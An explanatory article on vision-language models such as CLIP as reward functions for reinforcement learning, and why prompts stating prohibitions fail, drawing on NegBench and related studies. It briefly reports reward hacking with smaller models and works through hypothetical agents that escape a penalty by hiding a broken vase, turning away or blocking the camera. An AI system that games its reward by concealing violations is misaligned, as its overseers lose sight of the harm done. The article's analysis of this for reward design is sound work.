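# Negation and prohibitions in prompts for vision-language reward models

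## How a written goal becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward. For many visual tasks, the rule that produces this number is hard to write in code. One alternative is to describe the goal in a sentence and use a contrastive vision-language model to score how well each camera frame matches it. The score can then serve as the reward. Such a model consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text, that turn their inputs into comparable lists of numbers. OpenAI's CLIP is the standard example.

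Goals often include what must not be present or must not happen. Contrastive models tend to treat a negated statement as if it affirmed the thing it mentions (affirmation bias), so a prompt that forbids something may end up rewarding it.

Two invented tasks illustrate the problem. In one, a robot arm must put a cup on a table without knocking over a vase on the same table. In the other, a wheeled robot must cross a room to a marked goal while avoiding a red zone on the floor. A fixed camera films each scene, and the vase and the red zone are in view throughout, whether or not the robot obeys. If the arm knocks over the vase, every later frame shows the damage, but if the wheeled robot crosses the red zone and drives out again, the final frame doesn't show the violation.

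### States, policies and return

A state is the full condition of the environment at one moment, including the angles of the arm's joints, the cup's position, and the tilt of the vase. At each time step, the agent chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The agent may observe only part of the state, for example through a camera image. Its policy is the rule for choosing actions based on what it observes.

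Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.95, a reward twenty steps away counts for about 36% of an immediate one. The designer's wishes affect training only through the rewards. If knocking over the vase lowers neither the immediate reward nor later ones, training won't teach the robot to avoid it.

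### How CLIP learns to match images and captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). An image encoder turns each picture into a vector, called an embedding, and a text encoder turns each caption into a vector with the same number of dimensions. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, measures how closely they agree. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

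Training proceeds in batches. A batch of N pairs yields N image vectors and N text vectors, hence N × N possible pairings, of which only N are true. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch held over a billion pairings. The encoders learn to raise the cosine similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the rest. Write c_ij for the similarity between image i and text j. The loss for image i, which the overview *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) sets out in textbook form, is then

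L_i = −log [ exp(c_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(c_ij/τ) ]

where τ, the temperature, controls how sharply the loss separates the right caption from the wrong ones. A mirror-image term does the same for each text over all images. The loss is small when an image's own caption outscores every other caption in the batch.

This is a ranking objective. It does not fix the zero point of the scores, because a constant added to every c_ij cancels out of the fraction. A cosine of 0.25 between a frame and a prompt therefore has no fixed meaning, such as "a quarter achieved", and is informative only when compared with other scores.

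### From similarity to reward

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, took the cosine directly as the reward. Let g be the embedding of the prompt and v(s) the embedding of the camera frame in state s. The similarity reward is

R(s) = cos(g, v(s)) = g · v(s) / (‖g‖ ‖v(s)‖)

Neither encoder receives any further training, which is what "zero-shot" means in the title. The text encoder processes the prompt once, before training starts. After that, the loop has four parts:

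1. **Render.** The policy picks an action, the simulator moves to a new state and draws a frame of it.
2. **Embed.** The image encoder turns the frame into a vector.
3. **Score.** The cosine between that vector and the prompt's vector becomes the reward, and the program stores it with the action and the states before and after.
4. **Update.** The learning algorithm draws stored steps from memory and shifts the policy towards actions that led to higher return.

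For the first example, the prompt might be "a cup standing on the table". Frames in which the cup hangs from the gripper should score a little lower than frames in which it stands on the table, and the arm learns from that difference. Each score depends only on the current frame, not on what happened earlier in the episode.

In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) turned the same cosine into a yes-or-no signal. They compared a frame with the stated goal and with a set of other goals, converted the similarities into probabilities, and gave a reward of 1 when the stated goal's probability passed a threshold. In tasks that involved opening apps on an Android device, they found that prompts of the form "Screenshot of … on Android" trained better agents than "Open …". They guessed that this was because CLIP's captions describe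 states of affairs, so describing the finished state works better than naming the action.

### The humanoid study

In their main experiment, Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot on eight tasks, most of which had no ready-made reward function. For each task, they used the first one-sentence prompt they tried. Training ran for 10 million steps in episodes of 100 steps, with a discount factor of γ = 0.95.

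| Prompt | Success rate |
|---|---|
| "a humanoid robot kneeling" | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot seated down, meditating in the lotus position" | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up" | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up, with both arms raised" | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits" | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up with hands on hips" | 64% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up on one leg" | 0% |
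| "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed" | 0% |

To get these figures, one of the researchers watched 100 episodes per task and counted an episode as a success if the robot held the posture for at least half of it. Rocamonde and colleagues tested the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward across four training runs, so the table shows the method near its best. They describe the protocol as very basic and possibly biased.

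The failures have two suggested causes. Standing on one leg may be impossible in the simulator because the humanoid's feet are round. Hands on hips and crossed arms look much like plain standing, and the researchers conjecture that current CLIP models cannot separate such small differences in pose. Other results also link the reward to what is easy to see. Kneeling succeeded in 36% of episodes with the simulator's original colours. More realistic textures raised that to 91%, and a better camera position to 100%. Model size mattered even more. The robot learned to kneel with the largest public CLIP model, but its success rate was 0% with three smaller ones. A companion article, *VLM-RM* (Lindner, Tan and colleagues, 2023), adds that smaller models led to some behaviour resembling reward hacking, in which an agent finds high reward without doing the task, and that this disappeared with the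 bigger models.

Every prompt in the table describes a posture to reach. The prohibitions were only on the human rater's checklist, which said that a kneeling robot "must not be losing balance", that hands on hips "must not be on the chest", and that a robot on one leg must not touch the floor with both feet. CLIP never received those conditions. When the robot met them, it was because a good instance of the posture happens to satisfy them. Putting a cup on a table doesn't rule out breaking a vase in the same way, since the cup can be on the table whether the vase beside it is upright or broken. The 100% scores are therefore good evidence that a similarity reward can convey a visible goal, but they aren't evidence either way about whether it can convey a prohibition.

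The study did use a second prompt in some experiments, and it is easy to mistake for a place to put one. This baseline prompt describes the environment in its default condition, for instance "a humanoid robot" with no posture named. Let b be its embedding, L the line through b and g, and all vectors of length one. The adjusted reward is

R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α · proj_L v(s) + (1 − α) · v(s) − g‖²

proj_L v(s) is the point on the line nearest to the frame's vector. At α = 0 the formula reduces to the plain cosine. At α = 1 the reward depends only on the frame's position along the line from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling", and ignores everything else about the picture, such as the colour of the floor. Values in between partially remove these other features. The adjustment smooths the reward. On a benchmark in which a car must climb a hill, it made the reward rise more steadily towards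 the top once the hill had a realistic texture. The results in the table above were obtained without the adjustment, and it did not fix the three tasks that fell short. Since b describes a neutral state, the method has no forbidden state to push away from. Later work on driving wrote the danger itself into a prompt and penalised resemblance to it.

### What a constant does to the return

Because CLIP's training leaves the zero point open, it matters whether the general level of the scores affects behaviour. In episodes of fixed length it has no effect on which policy is best. Add a constant c to every reward in an episode of T steps and the return rises by

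c(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)) = c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

whatever the agent does. With the humanoid settings, γ = 0.95 and T = 100, an extra 0.2 per frame adds about 4 to the return of every policy alike. Only differences between states can steer the robot. If an upright vase scores 0.26 and a toppled one 0.25, the penalty for toppling it is 0.01 per frame, however high both numbers look.

Adding a constant to every reward can still hurt learning. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) showed that standard discounted methods then perform much worse on continuing problems, which have no episodes. Subtracting the average reward fixes this.

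Adding a constant to every score can change what the agent learns when an episode can end early, because the agent then controls how many times it collects the constant. Suppose the wheeled robot's episode ends when it reaches the goal or after 100 steps, whichever comes first. Every frame away from the goal scores 0.20, and the goal frame scores 0.30. Without discounting, a robot that drives to the goal in 20 steps earns 19 × 0.20 + 0.30 = 4.1, while one that loiters for all 100 steps earns 20. Training therefore teaches the robot to stay away from the goal, even though the goal frame has the highest score. Subtracting 0.25 from every score leaves the prompt and the differences between frames unchanged, but driving to the goal now earns −0.9 and loitering earns −5, so the robot learns to go to the goal.

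The red zone makes this worse. A designer might try to enforce the prohibition by ending the episode whenever the robot enters the zone. This deters the robot under the original positive scores, because entering forfeits all later reward. But the shifted scores encourage it to enter, because reaching the zone in five steps earns 5 × (−0.05) = −0.25, which is better than the −0.9 for reaching the goal.

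This fault was already known in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's examples. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, identified an implicit bias in the reward functions of one family of such algorithms. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic environments, illustrates the problem with three states. If every reward is +1, the best policy prolongs the episode, and if every reward is −1, the best policy ends it at once. Rocamonde and colleagues removed early termination from their benchmark tasks for this reason. The usual version of CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, stops when the pole falls, so any positive reward would have taught the agent to balance it. Baumli and colleagues could let episodes end on success because their reward was 0 everywhere else, so the agent gained nothing by prolonging the episode.

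### Similarity rewards in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use these rewards, though recent robotics work often combines the cosine with other signals. *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) adds a CLIP score to hand-made rewards for simulated robots. Speed is a large part of CLIP's appeal. It scores a frame in about 5 milliseconds, while a model that first writes a caption of the scene needs about 2 seconds. In an offline test, the CLIP score rose as it should in 13 of 18 steps towards completion, compared with 12 for the best captioning method, a gap too small to rank them on accuracy. The score also subtracts resemblance to the episode's first frame, to encourage the robot to leave its starting position. In the vase example, this could reward the robot for knocking the vase over, because the first frame shows it upright.

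*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on driving, gives cosine similarity as the usual definition of a reward from a vision-language model. It uses CLIP to routinely score each overhead view, and uses a larger model that can reason over several frames only when a detector finds a safety-critical object.

Some newer methods work better than using the cosine as the sole reward. In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe CLIP scores as widely used but "noisy and fragile", and sensitive to the phrasing of the goal. They tested the plain similarity reward as a baseline on ten tasks. Its success rate was 1.00 on three of them (balancing a pole, straightening a rope and a soccer task), 0.33 on opening a drawer, 0.02 on hunting a cow in Minecraft and 0.00 on carrying a glass of water. Their own method shows pairs of frames to a generative model (one that answers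 in text), asks which frame is closer to the goal, and trains a reward model on the answers. This method had a success rate of 1.00 on all six tasks outside Minecraft.

Rewards from generative models still depend on how the prompt is worded. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports that vision-language reward models tend to give poor rewards without careful prompt engineering, and that false positives (high rewards for frames that should not get them) can severely damage what the agent learns. Its remedy is to tune the prompt's wording on three to ten demonstrations of the task before training begins.

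## What a prohibition asks of an image score

The humanoid prompts all described a posture, and a single frame could show whether the robot held it. Prohibitions are more varied. A prompt can forbid the presence of an object ("no people"), a state of an object (the vase on its side), an event (knocking the vase over) or entry to a region (the red zone). People don't usually separate these in ordinary speech, because someone who says "don't knock over the vase" usually doesn't want to find it on its side either. The distinction matters when the only evidence is one camera frame at a time, since a frame can show the vase on its side but may not show how it got there.

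### Objects, states, regions and events

If the prompt forbids people, a correct score is lower for a frame that shows a person than for the same frame without one. This is the easiest prohibition to check because what it forbids has its own appearance. Even so, the frame only shows whether there are people in the picture, and someone may be in the room behind the camera.

Prohibited states are harder to score than prohibited objects because the object is present whether or not the robot obeys. A correct score stays the same when a vase is present but falls when the vase tips over. The score therefore has to depend on the vase's pose, and small differences in pose were the suspected reason the humanoid never learned to cross its arms.

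The red-zone prohibition concerns the robot's position relative to a patch of floor, and both are in view throughout. A correct score falls when the wheels are on the patch. An overhead camera shows this clearly, but from a low camera, a robot standing in front of the zone can look as if it were inside. If the zone exists only as coordinates on a map, no frame shows it.

An event is a change over time, so no single frame shows all of it. One frame may show the gripper against a tilting vase, but the frames before and after it show only an upright vase and a fallen one. The cause also matters, because the robot hasn't violated the prohibition if a passer-by topples the vase. A correct score would drop at the step where the robot topples the vase, and finding that step takes at least two frames.

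Replacing an event with the state it leaves behind works well for goals. The Android prompts, for example, described the finished screen, and an open app is good evidence that the agent opened it. But replacing "do not knock over the vase" with "the vase is not on its side" changes what the prompt forbids, as three cases show.

| Case | Forbidden state: vase on its side | Forbidden event: robot knocks it over | What the current frame shows |
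|---|---|---|---|
| The robot topples the vase behind a box, out of view | Violation | Violation | A box |
| The vase lay broken before the episode began | Violation from the first frame | No violation | A broken vase |
| The robot breaks the vase and clears the pieces away | Violation, but only until the pieces are gone | Violation | A table without a vase |

If the vase had already fallen before the robot acted, a penalty for a fallen vase applies in every frame. In an episode of fixed length, this constant penalty doesn't affect what the robot learns unless the robot can make it stop. The robot could do that by standing the vase up, but also by parking between the vase and the camera. If the episode can end early, the penalty also gives the robot an incentive to end it.

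The opposite problem arises when the robot clears the pieces away. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a fallen vase lowers the score by 0.01 per frame, and that an empty table scores the same as an upright vase. If the robot breaks the vase with 60 frames left and leaves the pieces there, this lowers its undiscounted return by 0.6. If it sweeps them out of the picture after five frames, it loses only 0.05, over 90% less for the same damage.

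### Polarity, visibility and persistence

These cases yield three requirements. Polarity means that the score must fall when the forbidden thing appears. Take two states s and s′ that differ only in that s′ contains the violation. Then

R(s′) < R(s)

Polarity concerns only the direction of the change in score. A drop of 0.01 is in the right direction but may be too small to outweigh the reward for placing the cup quickly. Affirmation bias can make the score rise instead. *Omni-NegCLIP* (Xu, 2026) describes CLIP as having low sensitivity to "no", "not" and "without". The next section covers the measurements.

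Visibility means that the violation must show in the frame. A similarity reward depends on the state s only through x(s), the frame that the camera records in that state, so if x(s) = x(s′), then R(s) = R(s′) and polarity fails. This holds for every encoder, even a perfect one. Only changing the camera, the scene or the inputs to the reward can help.

Goals also need to be visible, but the agent has an incentive to keep them in view. Baumli and colleagues trained agents in Playhouse, a simulated home with a first-person view, to find objects, lift them and put them next to other objects. The camera moves with the agent, so the agent's actions determine which frames the model scores. To collect the reward for finding an object, the agent has to look at it. The true reward rose with the CLIP reward during training, and the researchers observed no reward hacking within their training budget.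 A prohibition would reverse the incentive, because an agent that had just knocked over a vase could escape the penalty by turning away. The Playhouse results therefore provide little evidence about prohibitions, even with the same camera and model.

Persistence means that a violation must still count after its traces are gone. If two episodes reach the same state, one through the red zone and one around it, a reward computed from the current frame is the same in both from then on. The return still includes the lower scores from the frames inside the zone, but the size of that penalty depends on how long the violation was in view. A robot that crosses the zone in three frames loses a third as much as one that takes nine, although "avoid the red zone" forbids both crossings equally.

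All four kinds of prohibition require polarity and visibility. Persistence also matters when the evidence can disappear, such as when the person walks out, the robot leaves the zone, or the pieces go in a bin. In those cases the reward needs some form of memory, which the section on whole-episode constraints treats formally. If a broken vase has to stay in full view where it fell, later images will still show it, so the reward doesn't need memory.

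### Whether a picture can express negation

Of the three requirements, only polarity depends on how the model handles language, and there is an old argument that pictures and negation do not fit together. Sol Worth, a filmmaker who became a scholar of visual communication, made it in a 1975 paper called "Pictures Can't Say Ain't". Gross (1980), in *Sol Worth and the Study of Visual Communications*, sets out the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

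1. A picture is something a person made in order to convey a meaning, and viewers infer that meaning through conventions they have learned.
2. All that a picture can show is what is on its surface.
3. Every picture leaves out countless things.
4. Nothing on the surface specifies which of the missing things the maker meant to deny.
5. So a picture alone cannot express that something is not the case.

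The first premise fits a robot's camera poorly because nobody composes each frame. This strengthens the conclusion, since nobody composed the frame to deny anything and the viewer has no such intention to recover.

Worth classed "no smoking" signs, an apparent counterexample to the claim that pictures cannot say "no", as linguistic uses of visual form, along with a red bar across an image. *When we say no we mean no* (Giora, Heruti and colleagues, 2008) accepts that such marks are "linguistic-like" and lie on top of the image, but argues that the picture as a whole can then express "no". It also argues that viewers often keep the crossed-out content in mind instead of replacing it with its opposite. A "no right turn" sign, for instance, does not bring "turn left" to mind. *Can pictures say no or not* goes further and concludes, from an analysis and a pilot study of advertisements, that pictures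 can express "no". These objections have little bearing on a reward model, because people design road signs and advertisements to communicate, whereas the frame from a robot's camera has no bar across the vase.

Philosophers have since drawn a stronger conclusion from the same observation. *Pictures Have Propositional Content* reconstructs an argument by Tim Crane (2009) and Mark Sainsbury (2005) about propositions, the true-or-false contents that declarative sentences express:

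1. If people cannot assert or negate a proposition by means of some kind of representation, representations of that kind have no propositional content.
2. People cannot assert or negate a proposition by means of a picture.
3. So pictures have no propositional content.

The paper rejects the first premise. A language with no word for fifteen cannot express that there are fifteen coins on the table, but its other sentences still express propositions. A gap in what a medium can express doesn't show that its contents are of a different kind.

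The paper accepts the second premise, however, for depiction alone. Painting something red does not depict it as not green. If it did, the painting would also depict infinitely many other negative facts, many of which no viewer is likely to notice. Leaving unicorns out of a picture also doesn't depict that there are no unicorns.

The paper then reverses the argument. Suppose someone holds up Jacques-Louis David's painting of Napoleon's coronation and says, "This is not how it was." The paper argues that the speaker has negated something and, since negation applies to propositions, the painting must have supplied one. Crane could reply that "this" refers to the picture's content, which need not be a proposition. That dispute matters less here than the fact that the negation comes from the speaker's words and applies to something the picture supplies.

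### A frame can still make a negated sentence true

In a similarity reward, too, the prompt contains the "no", and the frame only has to make the prompt true or false. A photograph of a bare table makes "there is no vase in this picture" true without expressing it. To check the sentence, a person looks for a vase and reverses the answer. Likewise, if d(x) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how clearly frame x shows a vase, then 1 − d(x) scores "no vase" in the right direction. So Worth's conclusion, even if entirely correct, does not show that an image score must fail on prohibitions.

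Nor does the form of the cosine rule it out for a single prohibition. As a simplification, suppose that adding a vase to a scene always shifts the frame's vector by the same amount u, and ignore changes in the vector's length. With g as the prompt's vector, the score changes by

ΔR ∝ g · u

This product should be positive for the prompt "a vase" and negative for "no vase", so the text encoder would have to place the two prompts on opposite sides with respect to u. This is geometrically possible, but whether CLIP's text encoder does it has to be tested. It is much harder to determine whether one set of vectors could do it for all objects and all sentences at once.

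Every picture leaves out most things, so a caption like "there are no elephants" is true of nearly all of them. CLIP's ranking loss rewards captions that single out the right image in a training batch, and this one would do almost nothing to help. A negated sentence can therefore be true of an image and still be a poor caption for it. A designer who forbids something needs the score to reflect whether the sentence is true, but the score was trained to reflect how well a caption distinguishes its image from others.

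A single frame can show that the picture contains no vase, that the visible vase is upright or, from a good angle, that the robot is outside the zone, but it cannot show that the robot has not knocked over a vase, because that depends on what happened earlier.

### Presence-based and absence-based negation

Researchers who test models on negated captions use still images, and their tests come in two types that are easy to mix up. Xu formally defines both. A caption can be written as C = (r, {O₁, …, O_N}), where the O's are the object words and r is the rest of the caption.

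Presence-based negation picks an object word O_j that is already in the caption and attaches "no", "not" or "without" to it:

C′ = (r, {O₁, …, O′_j, …, O_N})

Absence-based negation picks an object O_a that could plausibly be in the image but isn't, negates it, and adds it to the caption:

C′ = (r, {O₁, …, O_N}, O′_a)

Suppose a photograph has the caption "a cup and a vase on a table". A presence-based version is "a cup and no vase on a table", which is false of the photograph and should score low. An absence-based version is "a cup and a vase on a table, with no flowers", which is true and should score reasonably high. A model that lowered the score of every caption containing "no" would handle the first version correctly but wrongly penalize the second.

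In reinforcement learning, the prompt stays the same while the frames change, so one negated prompt can be either type of negation. "A table with no people" is an absence-based negation while the room is empty and becomes a presence-based one when somebody walks in. Polarity requires the score to be higher for the empty room, and success on one type alone doesn't guarantee that. According to Xu, earlier models trained for one type did worse than ordinary CLIP on the other (see the section on retrained encoders).

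Xu's formulas negate object words, so they best fit prompts like "no people". The benchmark Xu uses for absence-based negation also covers absent actions and attributes, which brings it closer to forbidden states. But the vase in the cup task and the red zone in the driving task are supposed to be in the picture. A model could handle "no vase" perfectly and still give the wrong score for "without knocking over the vase".

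### Three uses of "negative"

The word "negative" has several meanings in this literature, and only some of them involve a prohibition. A negated prompt states the prohibition with a word such as "no" or "without", as in "a cup on a table, with no fallen vase". Its similarity to the image counts towards the reward, so the reward depends on how the text encoder handles the negating word. A negative goal describes the forbidden state in affirmative words, such as "a vase lying on its side", and the designer subtracts its similarity from the reward. The subtraction expresses the prohibition, so the encoder doesn't have to process a negation.

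The negative captions of Baumli and colleagues are distractors. For a frame with embedding f and a goal caption l with embedding g(l), the probability behind their yes-or-no reward is

p = exp(f · g(l)/τ) / Σ_l′ exp(f · g(l′)/τ)

The sum runs over the goal and its distractors, and β is the threshold p must pass. Baumli and colleagues drew the distractors at random from the list of tasks and kept them fixed throughout training, so that the same frame always earned the same reward. Each distractor is a task the agent is allowed to do and may have to do in another episode. When the goal is to open Gmail, a caption about the calculator gives the model something to compare with, but doesn't mark opening the calculator as wrong.

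A designer could include a forbidden state among the distractors, although Baumli and colleagues did not try this. Suppose the goal is "a cup standing on a table", the only distractor is "a vase lying on its side", the temperature τ is 0.01 and the threshold β is 0.9. With the cup in place and the vase upright, similarities of 0.27 to the goal and 0.24 to the distractor give p ≈ 0.95, and the agent gets its reward. If the vase has fallen and the distractor also scores 0.27, p drops to 0.5 and the reward is 0. The distractor can therefore block the reward without any negating word in the prompt. But while the cup is still in the gripper, the reward is 0 whatever the state of the vase, so the agent loses nothing at the moment it knocks the vase over. If it then pushes the vase out of the picture before putting the cup down, p rises above β and the agent gets the full reward.

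## Why contrastive models reward what a prompt mentions

Whether CLIP's scores for negated prompts meet the polarity requirement is an empirical question. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) report the fullest measurements in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*. They built a benchmark called NegBench and call the pattern they found affirmation bias.

### How NegBench tests negation

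NegBench has about 79,000 examples in 18 task variations. The examples come from two collections of labelled photographs (COCO, with 80 types of object, and VOC2007, with 20), a set of video clips, a set of chest X-rays, and images the researchers generated. The generated images account for about half the examples.

A useful negated caption names an object that is missing from the picture but that a viewer might expect to see there. For the photographs, the researchers counted how often objects appear together and picked a missing object that often accompanies one in the picture, such as a fork in a kitchen scene. For material without object labels, they used a language model to suggest objects and an object detector to check that they were absent. They then put the objects into template sentences and, for most tasks, used a language model to paraphrase the sentences into more natural English.

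In the first task, retrieval, the model receives a caption and ranks a collection of images by similarity to it. The captions use absence-based negation, adding a statement such as "There is no fork in the image" to the original description. The measure is recall@5, the share of captions for which the right image ranks in the top five.

The second task is multiple choice: the model receives an image and four sentences, and its answer is the sentence most similar to the image. The sentences follow three patterns: affirmation ("This image includes A"), negation ("This image does not include B") and a hybrid ("This image includes A but not B"). Only one of the four is true, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. The other three are hard negatives, which are close to the true sentence but affirm an absent object or deny a present one.

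The generated images come in pairs that differ in one object, such as an armadillo with a cactus and an armadillo without one. (The total is 10,000 pairs according to the paper's main text, but 10,000 images according to its appendix.) These pairs are the part of NegBench closest to a reward model's task of scoring two frames of the same scene when only one contains the forbidden object.

### What the baseline models scored

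In COCO retrieval, adding a true negated statement to the captions lowered recall@5 by 6.8 points for OpenAI's CLIP, from 54.8% to 48.0%. Two versions of CLIP trained on other data lost 7.6 and 7.7 points. A model that ignored the added statement would have lost nothing, so naming the absent object probably led the models to rank images containing it higher. The captions' extra length could also explain part of the drop, since Alhamoud and colleagues compared only original and negated captions.

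Recall@5 fell further with the paired images. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP with extra training on sentence structure, lost 23.0 points, and ConCLIP, which had extra training on negation, lost 18.0. A search fails on recall@5 only if at least five images outrank the right one. The paired image with the extra object can be only one of them, so a negated caption must also have raised the scores of images from other scenes.

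The multiple-choice figures need more care because they changed between versions of the paper. The first preprint from Alhamoud and colleagues reported that base CLIP scored 15% on COCO and 8% on VOC2007, well below chance. In the revised text, most models score at or slightly above chance, and CLIP scores 39% on COCO, the highest value in that comparison. The abstract of the conference paper (CVPR 2025) matches the revised text.

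| Measure | First preprint | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, multiple choice on COCO | 16.3% (15% in the running text) | 39.2% |
| NegCLIP, multiple choice on COCO | 10.2% | 28.6% |
| CLIP, multiple choice on video | 20.1% | 32.1% |
| NegCLIP, multiple choice on video | 15.3% | 27.3% |
| CLIP, loss of recall@5 on COCO | 6.8 points | 6.8 points |

The revised figures are the ones to use, though an appendix table in the revised version still lists 16.27% for CLIP on COCO. The claim that CLIP does worse than guessing overall therefore rests on the replaced numbers. Both versions support the claim that CLIP handles negation badly, since 39% is a poor score with four options.

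On VOC2007, CLIP answered 82% of questions correctly when the true sentence was an affirmation and 3% when it was a negation. If it were only guessing on the negated questions, it would score near 25%, so the 3% rate means that something steers its scores towards a wrong answer.

### Why a model can do worse than guessing

The bag-of-words reading explains the direction of these errors. In a simple version, a model scores a sentence by its content words alone. One NegBench example is a photograph of a person with no fork. We can represent the photograph by a unit vector for "person" and each sentence by the normalised sum of its content-word vectors, with "person" and "fork" orthogonal.

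| Option | True? | Content words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person is present, but there's no fork | Yes | person, fork | 0.71 |
| A fork, with no person in sight | No | fork, person | 0.71 |
| A fork is shown | No | fork | 0.00 |
| No person is present | No | person | 1.00 |

"No person is present" gets the highest score because it mentions only what the photograph contains. When the true answer is a plain negation, such as "There is no person" for a photograph of a motorbike, it mentions only what is missing and scores 0. A bag-of-words scorer would fail nearly all such questions, as CLIP did. Most of the models that Alhamoud and colleagues tested often made this mistake, choosing sentences that say a visible object is absent.

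This also shows why total accuracy is of little use by itself. It depends on how many questions have a negation as the true answer and on which false options are offered with it, and neither matters to a designer who wants to use the score as a reward.

### Larger and newer models

In the humanoid study, the robot learned to kneel only with the largest public CLIP model, but Alhamoud and colleagues found that size did not help with negation when they compared versions with 86 million, 307 million and 632 million parameters. In the older figures, kept in an appendix table, the three sizes scored 24%, 22% and 32% on COCO and 45%, 37% and 37% on the generated images. The largest model therefore did better than the smallest on COCO but worse on the generated images. Two newer contrastive models, SigLIP and AIMV2, also failed to beat base CLIP.

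Testing three model sizes cannot rule out improvement at larger sizes. In *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 20 vision-language models from seven families on 7,379 two-choice questions that contained negation. The models performed substantially worse than on the original questions, and as model size increased, performance first fell and then rose. However, the benchmark tests question answering, which a similarity reward does not do.

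### What the text encoder does with "no"

To examine the text vectors directly, Alhamoud and colleagues wrote 24 affirmative captions for each object ("This image includes a dog") and 24 negated ones ("This image does not include a dog"). They embedded the captions and plotted the vectors with principal component analysis, which projects them onto the few directions in which they vary most. For CLIP and NegCLIP, the affirmative and negated captions overlapped. ConCLIP separated them but moved the negated captions of every object towards a single point, so "no dog" and "no cat" became hard to tell apart. A text-only encoder, included for comparison, separated the captions by both object and negation, which shows that text vectors can carry the distinction.

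Overlap in such a plot shows that negation isn't one of the main ways CLIP's caption vectors differ, but the vectors may still contain some trace of it. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just What's There*, used a different method to plot pairs such as "there is a woman" and "there is not a woman", and found that the two captions in each pair lay close together but did not coincide. They take this as a sign that the negated content can be extracted.

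Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, followed the word "no" through the encoder's layers. Their material was the "existence" part of a benchmark called VALSE, which has 505 images, each with a true and a false sentence that differ only in the negation, such as "There are no people" and "There are people". CLIP gave the true sentence the higher score in 68.6% of cases, where guessing gives 50%. To find out where the difference arises, they used causal tracing:

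1. Run the negated sentence through the text encoder and record the activations at every layer and word position.
2. Run the affirmative sentence, but at one layer and one position insert the activation recorded from the negated sentence.
3. Measure how far the similarity to the image moves towards the negated sentence's score.
4. Repeat for every layer and position.

The effect of the single replacement is d\*/d, where d is the original difference in similarity between the two sentences and d\* is the difference that the replacement produces. A value of 1 means that the replaced activation alone accounts for the whole difference.

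On the examples that CLIP classified correctly by a clear margin, the effect in the first layers was almost entirely at the position of "no". At layer 4 it moved to the last two positions of the sentence, and from layer 8 it was concentrated in the final one, which supplies the sentence's embedding. So the encoder does pass information about "no" into the vector that a reward would use. Only 8% of the encoder's attention heads (the parts that move information between words) attended noticeably more to "no" than to the word in the same place in the affirmative sentence. How strongly they did so was almost uncorrelated with whether CLIP classified the example correctly.

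The effect on the score is usually small. Quantmeyer and colleagues labelled 295 of 490 examples as ambiguous because the two sentences scored within one point of each other. CLIP usually multiplies cosines by 100 to get these scores, so one point is a cosine difference of about 0.01.

The gap between 68.6% on VALSE and 3% on NegBench's negation questions comes from the different alternatives the two tests offer. Both VALSE sentences mention people, so their content words match the image about equally well, and even a slight sensitivity to "no" can decide the answer. In NegBench, the true sentence mentions an absent object while a false one mentions a present object, and the content words affect the score much more than "no" does. CLIP does respond to negation, but the effect is often too small to change the outcome, so the bag-of-words reading is only an approximation.

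The fault may also lie partly in how the two encoders fit together. The title of *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) makes the general claim that this behaviour appears when the model compares images with text, but not within either encoder alone. NegCLIP's results are consistent with this. Its vectors for hybrid captions were better separated than CLIP's, yet its accuracy on hybrid questions stayed low, and Alhamoud and colleagues suspect a mismatch between its text and image vectors. Where the fault lies makes little difference to a designer as long as the reward is the cosine between the text and image vectors.

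### Why training leaves the bias in place

One proposed cause is the training data. People write captions about what a picture shows and seldom mention what it lacks. Xiao and colleagues cite an estimate that at most 0.7% of the captions used for training contain a negation. At that rate, a CLIP training batch of 32,768 image-caption pairs would include about 230 captions with a negation.

The other proposed cause is the contrastive loss. Alhamoud and colleagues attribute to Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, the point that contrastive training tends to ignore word order and subtle cues such as negation. The loss formula from the first section shows how this can happen. Take a photograph of a cup on a bare table with the caption "a cup on a table, no vase". Suppose a bag-of-words encoder gives this caption a similarity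 of 0.30 to the photograph and gives the other 32,767 captions, about dogs and beaches, 0.10 each. With a temperature of 0.01, the loss for the photograph is

L = log(1 + 32,767 · e^(−20)) ≈ 0.00007

The loss is almost zero although the encoder ignored "no", so training has almost nothing to correct. If the batch also contains a caption from another photograph, "a cup on a table, a vase", a bag-of-words encoder gives it 0.30 as well, and the loss rises to log 2 ≈ 0.69. The two captions differ only in the word "no", so the encoder must use that word to reduce the loss. Random batches from the internet rarely contain two captions this similar.

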